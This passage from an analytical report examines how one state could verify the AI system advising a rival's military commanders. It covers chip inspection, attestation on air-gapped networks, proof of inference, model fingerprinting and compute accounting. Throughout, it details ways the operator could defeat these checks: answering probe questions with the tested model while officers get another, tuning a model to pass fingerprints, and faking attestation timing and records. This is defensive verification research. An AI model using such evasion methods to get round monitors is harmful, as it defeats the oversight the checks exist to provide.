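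This process destroys the chip, so laboratories can test only a sample. Harack and colleagues object that no known method can prove two advanced chips identical. A laboratory could test dozens of chips and find them all perfect while the one in A's server had a backdoor. Harack and colleagues are also unsure whether laboratories could carry out every step on such complex chips.

Because A needs only one server, however, B could afford to test a very large sample. Suppose A buys 80 GPUs and B takes apart 72 chosen at random, leaving eight for the server. If the maker had altered one of the 80, B would have a 90% chance of finding the alteration. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the 72 GPUs would cost about $2.2 million, plus the laboratory work. A state could easily pay that to check a command system, but the method would be impractical for a data centre with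 100,000 GPUs. The maker must not know beforehand which chips will go into the server, and B needs an authentic design to compare the sampled chips with. The comparison would miss a backdoor in the design itself, because every chip would match the design.

B also needs reference values that don't come from the maker. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states produce them together by simulating a correct start-up on confidential computing hardware. For A's server, the states could build the firmware from the reviewed source code, start it on the machine they guarded jointly during the sealed test, and record the measurements. B would then not have to rely on NVIDIA's or Intel's published lists. But confidential computing protects the simulation only if B has some other reason to trust the hardware it runs on, so guarding the machine jointly and inspecting its chips matter more than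 the encryption.

### Several roots of trust

If no single device satisfies both states, they can use several. Harack and colleagues ask whether two or more independently designed systems could make the same cryptographic commitments about a data centre's network traffic. They also consider using three systems, one each from the prover, the verifier and a credible third party, which would alert everyone if the results differed.

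Each device would hash the configuration as it loaded on A's server and sign the hash with its own key. Even if A controlled its own device, it could not forge the other two signatures. If there were only A's and B's devices and their hashes differed, neither state could prove which hash was false, and B might have built its device to report a false hash to make A look guilty. A third device would let them identify which device differed from the other two, provided both states trusted the country that supplied it.

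A would worry that B's device could copy the weights, so Harack and colleagues propose letting only the prover's system copy readable data. The arrangement also fails if all three devices contain the same faulty component, which is quite possible when so few companies make advanced chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, name TSMC in manufacturing, NVIDIA in design and ASML in production equipment. They note that most companies in this supply chain are in countries allied with the United States. China might reasonably question whether American, Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers are independent.

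### A separate module around the AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the security functions out of the AI chip. The design, flexHEG, puts the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, in one tamper-proof enclosure. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can check them and sign a statement about what the AI chip is doing. The guarantee processor's design would be open to everyone, and all the states involved would monitor its supply chain. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the keys.

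B would then have to trust a fairly simple chip that experts from both states had examined, and would rely much less on NVIDIA. The AI chip could stay fast and secret. Harack and colleagues value this because chips simple enough to inspect after manufacture are likely to be slower than the best AI chips. But the guarantee processor would still have to keep up with the data passing through it, which limits how simple it can be.

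FlexHEG can also enforce rules. The guarantee processor could block forbidden computations, and changing the rules could require the agreement of a group of states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might block the AI chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update every three months or so, and that the enclosure could destroy the chip after tampering. In a military command system, these features would be kill switches of the kind China accused NVIDIA of building. A and B would do better to omit enforcement and use the module only to sign reports.

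Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. For military systems such as drones, they think it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody swaps out the module during a conflict. A command server raises a similar problem. O'Gara and colleagues likewise list protection against physical tampering by a state as an open challenge. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That estimate is probably optimistic for a device meant to withstand tampering by the state that owns it.

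### What nuclear inspectors have tried

Nuclear arms inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead before the owner dismantles it. A radiation detector could confirm this, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and displays only a result, such as a green or red light. The owner has to be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody wired the light to stay green.

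Britain and Norway began working on this together in 2007. They built a prototype that analysed gamma rays and gave a yes or no answer. They assumed that neither side would accept the other's equipment unexamined, so their scientists designed the prototype jointly from inexpensive parts. In June 2009 they rehearsed a dismantlement in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear state, Britain playing the state without nuclear weapons, and a cobalt source standing in for the plutonium. In 2010 they held a second exercise in Britain, which focused more on how inspectors could work inside a guarded weapons site.

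The work showed that it is hard to keep a device trustworthy for both sides after the design is finished. The host won't let inspectors take away a device that has measured a warhead, because it may hold secrets, so they can't open it to check whether the host altered it. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and examine. B could choose its GPUs the same way.

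*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II. Nobody designing a chip in 1975 could have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, so an expert can examine the whole circuit under a microscope. The prototype could compare the radiation from a test object with a stored reference, which suggests that such a check needs very little computing power.

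An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, millions of times as many as a 6502. If a 6502 could hash a thousand bytes per second, it would take about 32 years to hash a terabyte of weights. It could compare *m* with *r* and turn on a green light, but it would have to get *m* from a modern chip, which is what B doubts. The nuclear devices also had to work for only a few minutes with inspectors nearby, while A's server runs unattended for years.

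### How soon a trusted chip could exist

In a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips are robust. Chipmakers have an incentive to put speed and early release ahead of security. NVIDIA's chips lack a region used only for security, though many of the experts interviewed for the paper recommended one. Unless states make a major effort, Baker and colleagues expect flaws that nobody can repair. They accept that existing features might prove secure enough, but they don't count on it.

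Harack and colleagues at Oxford sound more hopeful. They estimate that a few years of serious effort would make rules on data centres verifiable. Their plan needs special verification hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to run the confidential tests.

The two groups disagree less than these conclusions suggest, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both works. The Oxford plan doesn't require today's chips to resist tampering by their owners, and Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify an advanced chip after manufacture unless the states built it cooperatively. Baker and colleagues also think new devices outside the AI chip could work eventually. The groups differ mainly over how soon a rival could trust such hardware. The RAND assessment applies to a server that A installs next year with ordinary processors. The Oxford timetable starts only when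 states begin to build the new hardware, and Harack and colleagues note that work on the equipment for inspecting Soviet missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty began years before the signing.

Funding so far is too small for a serious effort. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms. At $30,000 each, $10 million would buy about 330 H100s.

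## Evidence that does not rely on the chip's own report

No chip exists yet that both states could trust, so B needs evidence that would remain valid even if A had stolen the attestation key. B could recompute some of the system's answers on another machine, compare its behaviour with that of the tested system, ask for a mathematical proof that the tested system produced the answers, or measure the network traffic and power use of A's machines. These methods apply only to machines that A declares, so B would need other methods to find hidden ones.

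### Rerunning a sample of answers

Suppose A's server records every prompt, every answer and the seed of the random number generator. B picks some of these records at random. A machine that both states guard runs the tested configuration on the same prompts with the same seeds and reports only how closely the answers match. If A had used another model, the answers should differ.

Honest answers also differ, because rounding varies with the GPU, the software and the number of other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the highest-scoring token was always chosen. If the hardware and software stay fixed, special GPU code can make the results identical. B could then require an exact match, which should be feasible for a few servers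 in a headquarters. With mixed hardware, B needs to tolerate small differences.

Karvonen and colleagues check each token separately. The trusted machine reads the prompt and the finished answer together, which is three to five times faster than writing the answer, and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. Many inference engines choose tokens by adding random noise to the model's scores:

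zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, T is the temperature and gᵢ is noise that depends on the seed. The engine outputs the token with the highest z. The test measures how far A's token falls short of that:

δ = (highest z) − (z of A's token)

Suppose the trusted machine gives "hold" 7.31, "wait" 7.30 and "fire" 4.10. If A's server had written "wait", δ would be 0.01, which rounding could explain, but if it had written "fire", δ would be 3.21, which is too large for rounding to explain.

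To set the tolerance, the states would run the tested configuration on several acceptable machines, average δ over batches of tokens, and choose a threshold that only about 1% of honest batches exceed. Karvonen and colleagues did this for three models, with about a million tokens from each set-up. Their honest set-ups used two types of GPU, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then changed one thing at a time and counted how many tokens they needed to detect each change almost perfectly, with false alarms held to 1%.

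| Change | The two models with 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Stored results for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Detected with enough tokens |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand at most | Not detected reliably |

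When the trusted machine had the same GPU and software as the server, the test also detected the temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On mixed GPUs, a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps improved detection.

Setting the tolerance is partly a matter of judgement. One honest set-up of Qwen3-30B-A3B used different inference software and diverged about as much as the version with 8-bit storage. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group, but A might argue that such a set-up should count as acceptable. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and weekly checks, an honest A would fail about once every two years, so B should draw a second sample before accusing A.

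The shared seed makes the test harder to cheat. A simpler test measures only the average probability that the trusted model assigns to A's tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the altered model's temperature. They also compared compressed copies of the values inside the model, which exposed 4-bit weights after two tokens. But A could write any text, then run the tested model over it to produce the right values.

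The weak point is that A could fake the records by letting the officers use another system, then running the tested one on the same prompts. To prevent this, B would need A to commit to each answer when the officers receive it. The records must also include any documents, notes and tool results that went into the prompt, or the rerun will differ even if A used the tested system.

Sampling could miss a rare change. If another model wrote 1% of the answers, 300 random records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. But a single answer of 200 tokens may be too short to reveal a subtle change, because Karvonen and colleagues found that a slightly altered system often produced more than 95% of the same tokens. B should therefore ask for a random sample and all the records from any day with an alarm.

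Recomputing only part of each answer would take less computation. Jin and colleagues' AFTUNE recomputes random blocks of a model, but it does so inside a TEE, so it again relies on a chip's report unless both states guard that machine. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check in which the server commits to all its intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals those along a path through the model. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds and needs no copy of the model. But the server also has to reveal the weights along the path, so A would have to limit how often B could request a check.

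### Questioning the system

B could also take a behavioural fingerprint of the system. *AdaptPrint* (2026) calculates one from a system's responses to chosen inputs under a particular configuration. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of resellers that misrepresent their models, describes LLMmap, a tool that sends carefully designed questions and estimates how likely each known model would be to give the responses. B's experts could record the system's answers during the three weeks of testing and ask the same questions after deployment.

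Statistical tests can compare two systems more closely. In one that Karvonen and colleagues summarise, the checker takes one answer to each prompt from the system in question and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks the first answer among the others by the probability the trusted model assigns to each. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly if the systems are the same, whereas clustering at one end means the system differs from the trusted copy.

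These tests need no special hardware and cost little more than the queries. But *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that fingerprints taken only from answers perform far worse than those taken from a model's internals. The tests also miss rare behaviour. If A had altered the system's response to one prompt in 10,000, a thousand random prompts would have about a 10% chance of including an altered one.

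Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider could tune a changed system to give the old answers to the questions it expects, so that even unlimited queries wouldn't expose the change. *AdaptPrint* assumes that the model stays the same while someone questions it, but A could send B's questions to the tested model and the officers' questions to another.

B could try to disguise its questions as ordinary intelligence reports, so that A couldn't tell the two apart. But B's most important questions are about missile attacks, and A could hardly let a rival insert false attack warnings into a live command system.

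### Proving the computation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof could show B that a committed model produced a particular answer to a particular prompt, without revealing the weights. B wouldn't have to trust any of A's hardware, because a false proof has a negligible chance of passing the check even if A made every chip and wrote all the software.

Such proofs rely on random checks. Suppose A claims that multiplying two matrices, X and W, gives Y. Instead of repeating the multiplication, B can pick a random vector *r* and test whether

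X(W*r*) = Y*r*

If any entry of Y is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million. A real proof system expresses every step of the model as equations that allow similar shortcuts. It keeps the weights hidden behind a commitment and derives the random numbers from a hash of everything A has already committed to, so A can't choose numbers that would let a wrong result pass.

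These proofs became much faster in 2026. On 2 November Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype, alongside *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Its researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters per token. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from that model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents another system, which proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in a minute and a half. The table compares FlashProve and Solberg's system with zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI* measured.

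| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
| Proving time | 388 s for one inference | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | About 220 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |
| Size of proof | 0.18 MB | 141 MB | 19 MB per request |
| Time to check | 2.4 s | 19 s on one processor core | 17 s on 24 threads |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

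FlashProve would take about 77 minutes on one H100 to prove the sealed test of 500 answers, if each prompt and answer fit into 1,024 tokens. An older method would have needed nearly three years. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request. It can check every token of the answer at about the same speed, but Solberg notes that it then applies a looser rule than requiring each token to be the model's top choice.

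Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load. A could reduce the added GPU time by committing to every answer and proving only those that B later selects. At the 72-fold rate, proving a random 1% of answers would add 72% to A's GPU time.

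Both new systems prove a version of the model that computes with whole numbers, because ordinary rounding doesn't give exactly repeatable results. That version is a slightly different model. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every token. A would therefore have to deploy the whole-number version, and B's experts would have to test it. The whole-number version needn't perform much worse than the original. On two newer Qwen models, Solberg's method lost no more than 1.7 percentage points on two standard tests.

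FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, too few for many intelligence briefings. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens in about six and a half minutes, but Solberg estimates that around 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Infobae says the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove answers from ordinary, unmodified inference software. However, one test on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that the proof keeps the weights secret remains open.

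*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods, and that such a proof would let an auditor confirm it is the version outsiders evaluated. B would then not have to rely on A's chip to identify the model, but the code that waits for the officer would need its own proof. A proof also would not stop A from showing the officers another system's answers.

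### Watching traffic and power

Monitoring devices outside the chips could help B check which answers reached the officers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The prover stores the traffic and later shows that its declared work matches the hashes. In A's headquarters, the gateway would record a hash of each answer sent to the officers, so A couldn't substitute a cleaner answer before the rerun. B would have to be sure that the gateway covered every cable to the server and that the screens had no other source.

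The volume of data depends on where the tap sits. A thousand 200-token answers a day come to about a megabyte. Inside a server, eight links at 64 gigabytes per second each would carry about 44 petabytes a day. If the tap hashed this data in one-gigabyte pieces and kept 40 bytes per piece, its record would grow by less than 2 gigabytes a day. But A would have to store the 44 petabytes, or be able to recreate them, in case B asked about a piece.

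Understanding the traffic is harder than recording it. Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem to verify that a cluster ran only the declared workload, even using all the data that its chips exchange. A chip can do a great deal of work between transmissions. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would fit on a single B200 and could run there without sending anything to the other GPUs.

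*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes that power meter readings are difficult to falsify without physical modifications and may help identify the type of work. Researchers are now studying much finer measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current drawn by an NVIDIA H200, including some in which training was hidden inside declared inference.

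B probably couldn't use a meter to detect a change in the weights, because two models of the same size and design perform almost the same operations. A meter would be more useful for detecting activity on a supposedly idle server. Even then, A could run pointless calculations during the first months so that a high reading looked normal, and later replace them with real work. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work by its power use is likely to be difficult when a state is trying to deceive. They add that temporary access to the code would help, since the verifier could record what the declared work looks like.

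### Accounting for every chip-hour

The same measurements can help B to look for undeclared work on known machines. The method, called compute accounting, is a subtraction:

unexplained chip-hours = (known chips × hours) − declared chip-hours

Suppose A has 100 servers with eight GPUs each. In a 30-day month, the GPUs could provide 800 × 720 = 576,000 chip-hours. A declares 400,000 chip-hours of work and 176,000 idle chip-hours, which add up to the full total. B reruns samples of the declared work to check how long it takes and uses power meters to check the idle time.

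If B's total could be wrong by 2%, the margin of error would be 11,520 chip-hours. One server running all month uses 5,760, so two undeclared servers could run continuously within the margin. To notice one server among 100, B would need an error below 1%. If A needed that server only for the week of a crisis, it would use less than a quarter of the chip-hours it would use in a full month.

Scher and Thiergart propose using compute accounting to rule out large training runs, where such errors matter much less. A run on 5,000 chips for 90 days takes 10.8 million chip-hours, 625 times as many as one eight-chip server uses in the same period. The verifier only has to show that too few chip-hours are left for such a run, and an error of a few thousand wouldn't change that conclusion.

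Chip-hours also aren't very precise. A chip that is answering officers' questions may spend much of its time waiting, and a second system could run during that time without adding to the total. To detect this, B would have to know how efficiently the declared work could have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating that efficiency, along with the power the work should draw, as another open problem.

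### Finding a server nobody declared

Compute accounting can't include a chip that B doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so a registry could record each chip when it is made. Inspectors could then count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed.

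A registry would omit chips sold before it began, and A could hide small numbers of chips sold later. If A bought 100,000 chips and falsely reported 0.1% of them as broken and scrapped, it would have 100 untracked chips, enough for 12 servers. B could ask to see the supposedly broken chips, but A might object that they had held secret weights.

The states would also have to decide which chips count as AI chips, because registering every processor would be impractical. A small model can run on ordinary CPUs, which a registry of AI chips would not include. A recommendation of 200 tokens would take about a minute at the best speed that *Attestable Audits* measured on unprotected CPUs, which might be fast enough for a commander.

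A single server is also much harder to detect than a training cluster. If each eight-chip server draws ten kilowatts, a 5,000-chip cluster needs more than six megawatts, plus a large building and cooling equipment that a satellite might photograph. One server uses about as much electricity as a few kitchen ovens and fits in a cupboard-sized rack in any government office. It can also answer text prompts over a slow connection. Limiting the data that groups of chips can exchange with the outside is one of the more promising ideas for preventing secret training, but Scher and Thiergart designed those limits to leave text inference working.

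For inference, they suggest instead using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, then watching that data centre closely. This might work for a company that both governments supervise, but A could already have kept a copy of its own model elsewhere.

People are B's best remaining source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal. Suppose each person who knows about an undeclared system has a 1% chance per year of telling B, independently of the others. The chance that at least one comes forward within a year is then about 99% for a secret training project with 500 people, and about 10% for a server run by ten. Officers who read the system's advice would also know about it, so A would have a reason to keep their number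 small too.

Interviews could help if A agreed to them. B's experts might ask several officers separately how they receive advice in an exercise, then look for inconsistencies between their answers. However, A would know about the interviews in advance and could prepare the officers. Baker and colleagues also warn that better lie-detection technology would be open to abuse.

B's intelligence services could gather evidence without A's permission by recruiting an officer, intercepting messages or breaking into A's network. Such evidence is harder to use openly. If an intercepted message mentioned a second system, every attestation report from the declared server might still be valid, and A could cite them in its defence. B would have to choose between publishing the message, which would reveal to A what B could intercept, and making an accusation that other states couldn't check.

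## Attestation on air-gapped classified networks

Most of the checks so far need some exchange between B and A's machine, even if only a nonce goes in and a report comes out. A's command system is on a classified, air-gapped network with no outside connection. A's security staff have to clear anything B sends or receives.

### What runs on classified networks now

The best public evidence comes from the United States. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle will deploy their AI on the classified networks of the department (until recently the Department of Defense). Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 May 2026. The networks are at Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted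 data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). One stated purpose is to support decision-making in military operations, which would cover a system like A's.

The announcement names companies but not models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that NVIDIA's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models and that Reflection had not yet released a model. Anthropic's Claude had been one of the few models available in classified settings, largely through Palantir's Maven platform. After a contract dispute, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies.

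The new models will run in existing secure clouds. Amazon opened a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies in 2014, and Microsoft put GPT-4 on its own isolated cloud in 2024. Microsoft said the model could read files there without learning from them, so its weights should have stayed the same between updates.

The War Department doesn't explain how updates will arrive. Staff on isolated networks normally bring in files on drives that they have scanned for malicious code, or through a one-way link. A typical link is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no data can flow back. A network with such a link is not strictly air-gapped, but B still can't exchange messages with a machine behind it.

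The War Department also plans "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", with models from several companies. Every change of model would make B's test out of date. The department's staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months on GenAI.mil, its official AI platform. An agent with its own prompt and tools counts as a separate configuration and would need its own test. At three weeks per test, one team would take almost 58 years to test a thousand agents. A and B would therefore have to limit their agreement to a few systems, such as the one that advises A's commanders on attacks.

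### Getting a nonce in and a report out

A 256-bit nonce is 64 hexadecimal characters long, so B could give it to A on paper and an operator could type it in. An AMD processor's basic attestation report is 1,184 bytes, which fits in one large QR code. The machine could display the code on a screen for A's staff to print, so no drive or cable would have to cross the air gap.

The delay weakens attestation more than the air gap itself does. Suppose a courier delivers a nonce on Monday morning and collects the report on Friday evening. The report shows only that a chip signed *r* at some moment during those five days. A could run another configuration all week, load the tested one on Friday afternoon, answer the challenge and switch back. On a connected network, B could prevent this by requiring an answer within a few seconds, but a courier can't return one that quickly.

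Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative to the nonce in RFC 9334. A trusted source regularly sends every machine the same value, an epoch ID, which marks a point in time. B could broadcast a new signed random number every minute by radio, and A could feed it into the classified network through a one-way link. Each report would include the latest number. Nobody could have signed the report before B broadcast that number, and nobody could have signed it after A handed it over:

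broadcast of the number ≤ signing of the report ≤ handover to B

If A hands over the reports once a day, it could still run a different configuration until 11 p.m., then load the tested one and use the numbers saved since midnight to sign a full day's reports in a few minutes. Sending a hash of each report every hour through an outgoing one-way link would cut the time A has to do this to about an hour, but A's security staff would probably find an outgoing link much harder to accept than an incoming one.

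The TPM offers another way to check the timing, because it adds a clock reading and a restart count to every report it signs. If A signed 24 reports at 11 p.m., the readings would normally be minutes apart instead of hours. The machine's owner can move this clock forward but not back, and it stops when the power is off. A could therefore keep the tested machine off all day, start it at 11 p.m. and move its clock forward an hour between signatures. The restart count would then rise by one every day, which B could notice unless A had stolen the TPM's key.

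### Certificates, reference values and the date

The problems the air gap creates depend on where the report is checked. If the report can leave the building, B can check it on an ordinary connected computer, using current certificates and revocation lists from the chip makers. Only the nonce has to be carried in. If A won't release the report, a machine inside the network has to check it, and someone has to carry in everything that machine needs.

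Commercial systems usually assume an outside connection. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the key broker is an external service. The broker would have to move inside A's network, and if A ran it alone, A would be checking itself. The design also doesn't cover an operator who refuses to run a workload, so A could still keep a machine from responding.

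Certificates are the easiest item to carry. The certificate for a chip's key is a small file that stays the same until the firmware changes, so A can store it beside the server. If a firmware update changes the key, somebody has to fetch a new certificate from the maker, and the machine can't pass a check until the certificate arrives.

Revocation lists go out of date between deliveries. If a courier brings a new list every 30 days and the maker revokes a stolen key the day after a delivery, the checking machine will accept that key for another 29 days. Security screening could add a week. Some services avoid this problem by checking a certificate's status with the maker online each time, but an air gap prevents that. When a delivery is late, the states would have to decide whether to accept the expired list, which could let a stolen key through, or reject it, which would cause uncompromised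 machines to fail attestation.

Reference values suit an air gap better than the other items do. They change only when A changes the software, and every change must enter through one of a few guarded points. The two states could require A to record the hash of every incoming file, then compare that record with the signed manifests. A classified system also can't call a model on the public internet or update itself, which makes its configuration easier to keep constant than a commercial service's.

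The checking machine also needs a reliable date, or A could set its clock back and make an old revocation list look current. B's signed broadcasts would help, because the date can't be earlier than the newest broadcast the machine has received. But A controls the link and could block new broadcasts, so an old list would still look current. The machine would need its own timer and a rule to stop approving anything if no broadcast arrived for, say, an hour.

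A machine running the tested configuration will therefore fail attestation more often behind an air gap than outside one. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that a refusal conceals a real violation. A and B could adopt the same rule for missing reports, but they would have to allow for broken links and late couriers, and A could use that allowance to hide a violation.

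### What a report would tell a rival

Even a report that shows full compliance gives B information it could use against A.

| What B receives | What B could learn | How A could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identities | Which reports come from the same machine, and perhaps which shipment it came in | Check identities inside the network |
| Number of reports | How many servers A has | Send the same number every day, with dummies |
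| Firmware and software versions | Which known security faults A hasn't repaired | Check versions inside, or use salted hashes |
| Restart counts and times | When A repairs, moves or prepares the system | Send reports in weekly bundles |

Harack and colleagues suggest a way to hide the number of machines. A would combine the commitments from all its machines in a hash tree and send only the root. If the tree always had 1,024 leaves, A could fill four with real reports and the rest with random numbers. B would receive 32 bytes a day whether A had four machines or 400.

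The timing of sensor readings can also reveal a data centre's location. Harack and colleagues discuss sensors that would guard a sealed military data centre and send out time-stamped readings. B could set off a minor earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, see when the sensors registered it, and work out the data centre's distance from the source. A few such events from different places would give its position. A could reduce the risk with shielding and less precise sensors, or by processing the readings only inside a system that hides them from B.

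A also has to worry about data hidden in the report itself. Suppose A uses a foreign processor whose maker secretly works for B. Common signature methods put a fresh random number into every signature, so the same message has many valid signatures. The chip could try random numbers until the last byte of the signature matched one byte of a secret key. This would take about 256 attempts, and A couldn't distinguish the result from any other valid signature. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes, so hourly reports could leak all of it in 32 hours.

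A could avoid the leak by sending only a yes or no. Harack and colleagues propose that human assessors in a closed facility send out one bit for each judgement, perhaps by raising flags that both states could watch from far outside the fence. It would be hard for a chip to leak a key this way, because about half its answers would have to be wrong. But B would have to trust whatever raises the flag, and it would lose details that might help it find the cause of a failure.

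### The parts B never tested

The deployed system also contains material that A would never have shown B. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, reports, citing a lawsuit for government records, that the US military wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". A military version may therefore behave quite differently from the public product of the same name. If B had tested only the public product, it would have learned little about how the military version responds to a request for a target list.

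Open models make part of this easier, because B can download Nemotron's weights, study them and calculate their hash without asking anyone. If A ran the same file, B could match its hash to a model it had already studied. But TechSpot points out that openness also lets armed forces modify a model for their own purposes. B would not recognize the modified file's hash.

A could load its secret prompts into the sealed test machine, so that B's experts could test the system with them without reading them. This would probably make the machine classified equipment under A's own rules. B then couldn't take it home to check for tampering, and A might insist on destroying its memory. Tools are harder to include, because a simulated early-warning service can imitate the real one's format but not faults that A keeps secret or hasn't discovered. No test can include the live intelligence that the system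 will receive once deployed, because it doesn't exist yet.

A successful check would tell B more about some parts of the deployed system than others. B could match the weights, inference engine and code that waits for the officer to versions its experts had examined. It could match the secret prompts and tool definitions only to salted commitments, which would show that A hadn't changed them since the test without revealing what they say. For live data, B could match only the program that lets the data in.

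That might be enough if B's main concern is the officer's confirmation. The two states could put this rule in a small separate device on the line between the AI system and the weapons units. Harack and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which one state declares that a computer will send only certain kinds of message and the other installs simple hardware that confirms this. Experts from both sides can examine such a device far more easily than an AI server. B would still have to establish that no other line led to the weapons units.

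A might fear that the device could also block its orders in a war. According to Harack and colleagues, when the United States considered sharing technology to secure Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, Pakistan worried that the technology would let Washington prevent it from using its weapons, and no method available at the time could settle the question. A device that only recorded orders would reassure A more than one that could stop them, but it would not prevent A from breaking the rule.

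### Committing now and disclosing later

State A could give state B evidence without revealing current secrets by committing to its records every day and opening them months later. Harack and colleagues separate four steps: a state follows a rule, it commits to a record, its rival checks the record, and the rival responds to any violation. An agreement can put long gaps between these steps. The state being checked usually wants a longer delay, so that the information loses its military value, while its rival wants a shorter one. The states could start with a long delay and shorten it as they gain confidence.

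Suppose the agreed delay is six months. Every hour, A's machine produces an attestation report that includes B's latest broadcast number. It also records every model it loads and makes a salted commitment to each prompt and answer. At midnight it combines the day's records in a hash tree, and A sends B the root. Six months later, A opens that day's records in a facility that both states guard. Software there checks the reports, reruns a sample of the answers on the tested configuration, and reports to B whether everything matched.

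On 3 March, during a crisis, A deletes the code that waits for the officer. It restores the code two weeks later. If A committed to honest records, B will discover the change on 3 September. If A wants to hide it, A has to prepare a false record before midnight on 3 March and another on each of the following 13 days. The false records would have to get all of this right:

- Each hourly report needs a valid signature over *r* and the number that B broadcast during that hour. A would need a stolen key or a second machine running the tested configuration.
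- The clock readings and restart counts have to fit with the honest records from 2 March and 17 March.
- The list of loaded models must continue the same chain of hashes, without an entry for the altered system.
- The answers must match what the tested configuration would produce from the recorded prompts, documents and random seeds. A would have to run that configuration on the same day to generate them.
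- The records must agree with events that B saw for itself. If B's satellites photographed A's bombers dispersing at 2:10 a.m. on 9 March, the records should contain advice and an officer's decision from before then.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because A doesn't know what B has seen and can't correct a mistake once the root has left the building. A therefore can't decide in August to cover up what it did in March. Because of the commitments, it would have to plan the deception in advance and carry it out every day without an error.

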